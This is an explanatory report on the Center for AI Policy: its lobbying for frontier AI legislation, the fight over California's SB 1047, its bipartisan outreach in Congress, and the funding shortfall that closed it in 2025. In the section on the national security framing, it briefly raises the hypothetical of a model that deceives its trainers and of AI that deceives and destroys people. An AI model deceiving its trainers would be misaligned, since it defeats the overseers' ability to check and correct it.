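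| US AI Safety Institute | Called reported plans for mass layoffs in February 2025 an "alarming threat" | The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |
| Testing of AI systems that federal agencies buy | Supported it in a letter to the White House budget office in March 2025 | The budget office issued new rules on buying and using AI in April 2025 |

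Of these, Senator Mitt Romney's Preserving American Dominance in AI Act came closest to what Green-Lowe wanted. It covered the use of frontier models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks, but not misalignment. CAIP also took weapons seriously as a risk separate from misalignment. The joint report on whistleblowers warns that language models can already refine experiments for designing viruses, and that future design tools may help someone tailor a virus to a specific population.

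CAIP supported partial measures because it thought it might get them, and it kept asking for the model bill as well. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) observes that an election year leaves Congress little time for major legislation, and therefore asks for cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection. *CAIP Proposes 2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which came out the day after Donald Trump took office, had nearly the same priorities.

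### SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which was much closer to the frontier AI legislation CAIP wanted. The bill would have required companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model to adopt basic safety protocols and keep the ability to shut the model down. CAIP organized a letter from five groups, including the consumer advocacy organization Public Citizen, urging Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. CAIP's *Governor Newsom Must Support SB 1047* (2024) describes the bill as "remarkably light-touch" and stresses that small startups would fall below the threshold.

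As Newsom's deadline to sign or veto SB 1047 approached, CAIP stopped being diplomatic. Newsom had suggested that the five AI bills he had already signed might have to be enough. The Center for AI Policy's *There's No Middle Ground for Gov. Newsom on AI Safety* (2024) objects that a law against unauthorized digital clones of actors does nothing about biological weapons or attacks on power grids. It adds that a veto would mean Newsom cared more about his Big Tech donors than about the safety of Californians.

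Newsom vetoed the bill five days later. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His best argument was that the bill selected models by cost and computing power, so it would miss smaller, specialized models that might turn out to be just as dangerous, and the public might feel safer than it was. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting.

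CAIP had a decent reply to the point about high-risk settings. The Center for AI Policy's *Letter to the Editors of the Financial Times* (2024) argues that nobody can confine a general-purpose model to one industry, and that a model designed to translate documents could end up controlling a power grid. The letter doesn't address small models, and CAIP opened itself to more criticism on this point the next year by setting the threshold in its own bill at $1 billion, ten times higher. Even so, the danger from small models seems a better reason to add rules for them than to veto the rules for large ones.

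In *California Legislators Not Equipped to Rework AI Law*, Omaar (2024) made a broader objection in reply to the same Financial Times editorial. She thought legislators did not yet know enough about how AI causes harm in the real world to write effective rules, and that redrafting would not fix this. CAIP conceded some of this in December 2024, when it wrote that there was more science to be done but that it was "not too early to start collecting reports from AI developers". Omaar's objection is stronger against detailed safety standards than against a duty to report, since reports are one way for legislators to learn what they don't yet know.

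In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Condemns Governor Newsom’s Veto of Critical AI Regulation Bill* (2024), Green-Lowe said that OpenAI itself could not rule out catastrophic harm from its latest model, o1-preview, and that the next year's models would be more dangerous. CAIP urged Newsom to work with legislators on similar measures in the next session. Newsom more or less did so, signing a narrower frontier AI law, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. This suggests that CAIP's donor explanation for the veto was too simple.

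### The Trump administration and the states

When Trump named the investor David Sacks as his AI adviser, CAIP said it looked forward to working with him. In March 2025, two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American developers with its R1 model, CAIP responded to a White House request for ideas on AI policy. *CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits* still puts compulsory third-party audits first, but now presents them as a way for security agencies to understand threats and check that leading systems are safe.

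Green-Lowe also called for stronger export controls on advanced AI chips, more federal research into explaining how AI systems work, and recognition of frontier AI as essential infrastructure. CAIP wanted developers to plan for emergencies and asked for better protection of civilians against drones. Chip controls apply to sellers and exporters of hardware, so they could slow Chinese developers but would not require American companies to test their AI systems. The White House's July 2025 plan backed interpretability research and tighter enforcement of chip controls, but it did not include mandatory audits.

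Meanwhile, House Republicans were trying to stop states from regulating AI. On May 22, 2025, the House passed a budget bill that included a moratorium on state AI rules, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. Bullock and Arnold call Obernolte, who had introduced the House whistleblower bill a week before the vote, the driving force behind the moratorium. The Senate removed it in July by a vote of 99 to 1.

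The best argument for a moratorium is that fifty states could write incompatible rules, and a developer whose model is available everywhere would have to obey all of them. A start-up would find this harder than Google would. But few such conflicts have emerged so far for frontier models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, draws heavily on SB 53, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that developers do not yet face the extra burden that supporters of preemption predicted.

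In its letter to the Financial Times, CAIP had agreed that federal rules would be better, but said that states could not wait for them. That is a reason to oppose a moratorium that replaces state laws with nothing, but a much weaker reason to oppose preemption as part of a strong federal law. Green-Lowe also preferred legislation from Congress to state laws.

SB 53 also has whistleblower protections, but they are weaker than those in CAIP's joint report. They apply only to the largest developers and to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who could use them. The 2026 federal framework for testing models before release is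 formally voluntary, but the administration has restricted particular models.

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were debating a bill that would require AI companies to show they were taking reasonable precautions against harm (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Its legal duty of care and power to stop a release are close to what Green-Lowe had asked for. Democrats have since made their own proposals. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, and a framework by the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee for addressing catastrophic risks.

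## How CAIP lobbied Congress and why it closed

CAIP had two lobbyists to promote these positions to 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. Green-Lowe did not expect them to get the model bill passed in any particular year. He wanted congressional staff to become comfortable with the proposal and the people behind it, so they would turn to both when something made Congress want to act.

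Green-Lowe thought a mass movement might change the politics, but that one strong enough was many years away, if CAIP could build one at all. He considered a warning shot more likely, meaning an AI incident serious enough to change politics but small enough for normal government to continue. His precedents included the September 11 attacks, which led to the Patriot Act, and the 2008 financial crisis, which led to the Dodd-Frank banking reforms. He thought safety advocates had already wasted one opportunity. In spring 2023, warnings from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Sam Altman alarmed Congress, but the advocates had no bill to offer and no network in Washington to promote one.

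### Half an hour a year

Green-Lowe set out his case for lobbying in seven 2025 posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He imagined a congressional staffer who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas, which leaves 500 hours for each. If one area has 20 topics with 25 proposals each, every proposal gets one hour a year. He thought interruptions cut that to about 20 or 30 minutes. This rough estimate explains why he had little faith in sending people long papers.

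CAIP therefore tried to make its case in person. By Green-Lowe's account, it had half-hour meetings about once a quarter with most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate. Some of them needed basic information. In December 2024, he met with staff from at least five offices who were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. In April 2025, the director of a district office asked him for something explaining what a data center is.

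CAIP did much of its other work to get more of these meetings. It held expert briefings on subjects staff already cared about, such as AI and music or AI and education, and happy hours where staff could meet researchers. Its op-eds and newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly*, were partly meant to persuade people directly, but Green-Lowe thought it mattered more that staffers who had seen CAIP in the news would be more likely to accept a meeting.

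Staff also wanted to know whom CAIP represented and what other interest groups thought of its ideas. So CAIP kept in touch with industry, open-source developers and copyright holders, and recruited student AI safety groups. In February 2025, it brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks on live systems. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, toured the exhibits for half an hour. Green-Lowe planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington that fall, but CAIP closed before then.

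As a 501(c)(4), CAIP could lobby freely and endorse candidates. An ordinary charity could have run its briefings and student program, but charities may not endorse candidates. In October 2024, CAIP endorsed Tom Kean Jr., a Republican congressman from New Jersey, and Caroline Gleich, a Democrat running for the Senate in Utah. Both had answered its questionnaire on AI safety (Center for AI Policy, 2024).

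### Courting both parties

Choosing one candidate from each party fitted CAIP's general approach. One of its lobbyists had worked for a Republican congressman and another staff member for a Democratic congresswoman. The Center for AI Policy's *Bill Endorsements* page lists seven bills whose sponsors published its support, and four of them have a named sponsor from each party. Green-Lowe recommended running drafts past a colleague from the other side. He also thought that about four hours of training would cure most advocates of comparing AI to global warming or COVID in front of Republicans. (He used COVID as an example of a warning shot himself, but in an appeal to donors.)

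CAIP talked to conservatives about national security, China and private auditors, as it did in its proposals to the Trump White House. Green-Lowe also advised matching a proposal to a politician's existing interests, such as by talking to Senator Grassley about whistleblowers and to Senator Josh Hawley, who distrusts Big Tech, about audits. In his answers to the questionnaire, Kean supported security audits as a defense against Chinese theft of intellectual property.

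The national security framing gave Republicans a reason to support audits even if they didn't believe in misaligned superintelligence. But an audit that checks whether a company's servers are secure can miss a model that deceives its trainers, so people who agree on the need for audits may not agree on what to check. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives money to AI safety projects, told Green-Lowe that CAIP seemed to be confusing unreliable AI in critical systems with AI that deceives people and wipes them out. He also worried that CAIP might give up a clear message to gain influence. Green-Lowe said CAIP would never do that and sent him three recent articles that openly discussed existential risk.

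### What the meetings produced

By May 2025, Green-Lowe counted 406 congressional meetings, 20 events and 46 appearances in mainstream media. CAIP had also published 122 blog posts, 70 newsletter issues and 14 research papers. This was a lot for a group that averaged about six full-time staff over nearly two years. But the meetings averaged only about 50 a quarter, or fewer than one for every ten members of Congress. The pace presumably rose as CAIP hired, but "most of the people" responsible for AI policy must have meant a fairly small group of key offices and committees.

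These figures measure activity, and there is much less evidence of results. Green-Lowe's best claim is that three senior congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, such as edits that strengthened a safety office or kept its officials financially independent. He would not name the offices because that would have broken Washington's norms, so outsiders can't check the claim. The bills did not pass, so the edits changed no law. He blamed an unusually unproductive Congress, which is plausible.

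CAIP publicly supported about a dozen bills, and Green-Lowe said three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only group listed as endorsing a bill on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which he took as a sign of how few advocates were paying attention. CAIP also organized a letter in which twelve organizations asked congressional leaders to pass several bipartisan AI bills before the end of 2024, according to its *Coalition Urges Congress to Pass Responsible AI Legislation Before Year End*. This shows that some congressional offices found CAIP's endorsement useful, but not that it won the bills any votes.

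Six weeks after CAIP endorsed Kean, he wrote to the heads of the major American AI companies to ask how they were keeping their voluntary security commitments. Green-Lowe said the letter echoed some of the language in CAIP's questionnaire. The press release from Kean's office, *Kean Urges AI Companies to Tackle Security Risks Amid Rising Threats* (2024), mentions Chinese espionage, a hacker who got into OpenAI's systems and a Google employee accused of leaking trade secrets, but not CAIP. Kean therefore had his own reasons to write, though the questionnaire may have suggested some of the wording.

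Green-Lowe also claimed that CAIP had helped change media coverage of AI safety advocates, from suspicion about their billionaire donors to something close to admiration. He offered no analysis of the coverage to support this. A former colleague who wrote about the closure repeated most of these claims but said that "we don't really know" what impact CAIP had. The colleague thought CAIP had mostly been building relationships for later. That fits the warning-shot strategy, but it made CAIP very hard for a donor to evaluate after two years.

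### Running out of money

CAIP needed at least $1.6 million a year, almost all for the salaries and health insurance of ten people. When Green-Lowe published his appeal in May 2025, CAIP had about $150,000, enough for roughly five weeks. It had reached its full size only that January.

The year before, CAIP had raised money easily. Several donors had written six-figure checks after a half-hour video call, and Green-Lowe estimated that hiring someone took 80 hours of work while raising that person's salary took one hour. He hired as fast as he could find good people, but in 2025 funding fell by more than half.

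Most of the money for AI safety comes from a few funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. CAIP tried and failed to get money from Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the blogger Scott Alexander and the donor JueYan Zhang. Green-Lowe considered a smaller team but decided it would not work, because even two lobbyists were too few and they needed policy experts and organizers to support them.

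Readers of the appeal disagreed about whether to fund CAIP. One called it probably the best use of additional money and, after thinking it over, gave $10,000. Another warned that when every major funder has turned an organization down, there is usually a reason, even if none of them will state it publicly. A third found CAIP's achievements hard to verify and asked why it had said so little on the forum until it was about to close. Green-Lowe answered that CAIP had sent donors a detailed annual report and would gladly have taken any of them to a meeting.

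The appeal did not raise enough money. In the last post of his series, Green-Lowe wrote that he could not pay any staff and that CAIP had ceased operations "for now". He said the corporation and website would stay active and that he was willing to come back full-time if funding became available.

### Researchers or advocates

Green-Lowe thought funders had turned CAIP down largely because they preferred research to advocacy. Using websites and LinkedIn profiles, he counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers on US AI governance and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He left out CAIP's ten staff because they were likely to lose their jobs. Counting all of them as advocates would have lowered the ratio to about 3.1.

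He thought this was backwards, and compared the work to building houses. A surveyor is useful on a crew of 1,000, but on a crew of two, both people should be putting up walls. In the same way, he argued, a paper on AI policy helps only if somebody turns it into a bill and somebody else takes the bill to Congress. One reader mostly agreed with him but still thought research was very important because nobody had good enough answers yet.

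Green-Lowe attributed the imbalance to the funders' own staff, who were mostly researchers. He estimated that the five largest funders had the equivalent of 19 researchers and five political experts. To reach five, he counted one definite expert in full, five borderline cases as half each, and ten people with minor experience as 15% each. The exact ratio depends on these weights, but he found only one clear expert.

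His figures are good evidence that the field had few advocates, but they don't explain why funders rejected CAIP in particular. Open Philanthropy had recommended a large grant to another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation. In its rejection email to CAIP, which Green-Lowe published, Open Philanthropy said that several advocacy organizations were now doing great work and that there were not enough donors for all of them. It praised CAIP's thinking on policy, but doubted its "political aptitudes" and considered its lobbying record better than expected but not strong enough. Open Philanthropy also held 501(c)(4) groups to a higher standard, partly for tax reasons.

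Green-Lowe objected that the email contained no scores or benchmarks, such as how many bills CAIP should have edited for $2 million. He had spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services, where a program could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged. He said he might well have turned the job down if he had known the donors' expectations in 2023. One grantmaker replied that targets encourage cheating, since a group judged on its number of meetings could arrange hundreds of useless ones. Green-Lowe answered that a funder could also score the quality of the meetings. He was probably right that written criteria would have saved everyone time, but CAIP might still have scored badly on them.

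The former colleague gave more weight to CAIP's own mistakes. It had hired too quickly, put people in roles that didn't suit them and lacked some important skills, such as technical expertise. Without a clear direction, staff developed different ideas of what CAIP should be doing, and two members of the founding team left early. People who knew the funders said these problems mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy, and the colleague became more inclined to believe them. But nobody the colleague consulted thought CAIP had done more harm than good.

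Green-Lowe described some of the same events as bad luck with staffing. Much of the original volunteer team quit shortly after CAIP made its first professional hires, and until October 2024 he wrote all the funding applications himself while managing the staff and editing the model bill. The departures may also have hurt CAIP with funders. A Long-Term Future Fund manager who had worked at CAIP until February 2024 told Green-Lowe that advocacy in general seemed unpromising and that CAIP was not getting the results he wanted.

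Some forum readers suspected a profit motive, since several large donors have investments in AI companies or close ties to people who do. But one of these readers pointed out that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had funded CAIP. The former colleague didn't think profit was the reason and suspected that some funders trusted the companies more than CAIP did.

### The risk of backlash

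Funders also had reason to worry that lobbying could do harm. A clumsy campaign might make AI safety a partisan issue, or exhaust staffers' patience before a better group approached them. The policy writer Anton Leicht had argued that a failed bill can damage later ones, because politicians elsewhere may take a defeat like SB 1047's as evidence that the case for regulation is weak.

Green-Lowe replied that opposition would appear whenever anyone introduced a serious bill. He counted 299 federal lobbyists for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, and said at least one was bound to notice such a bill. A commenter who works in government relations thought the figure was misleading, since lobbyists often have many clients and some had represented both OpenAI and an AI safety group that year. Green-Lowe said he meant only that 299 people might spot a bill.

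This is a fair answer about opposition from industry, but it doesn't help much with partisanship. On that, he argued that an advocate who listens and stays polite is very unlikely to do net harm, and that training removes most of the remaining risk. Funders seem to have thought that avoiding harm took more skill. If they were right, doubts about CAIP's political judgment were a better reason to refuse it funding than similar doubts about a research group would be, because a research group's failures mostly waste money.

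### What happened in 2026

About a year after CAIP closed, events began to resemble the ones it had been preparing for. The Trump administration restricted new models in June 2026, and the Hugging Face break-in followed in July. McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were expressing a broader willingness to regulate AI by September. Bullis (2026) described dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

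Attention to AI did not quickly produce legislation. *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) found little agreement in Congress on what to do. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the November elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that after the elections, members formed a bipartisan caucus on AI and began planning for the next Congress.

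It is too early to say the warning-shot strategy was wrong. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of September 11 but took nearly two years after Lehman Brothers collapsed to pass Dodd-Frank. The Hugging Face break-in also did far less damage than either, so it may not have been a big enough shock to count as a warning shot.

The events of 2026 raise more doubt about whether Congress needed CAIP to have a plan ready. Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, which already included independent auditors, a month before the break-in and about a year after CAIP stopped work. If CAIP had survived, it could have lobbied to add its deployment permit. The administration also acted before Congress, although Green-Lowe had expected Congress to matter most. He does not seem to have commented publicly on the break-in or the restrictions.

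Leicht wrote in *The Flood* that Washington still had only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups in 2026. He expected people who had just made fortunes at AI companies to start spending on policy within a year, and worried there would be too few groups to use the money well.
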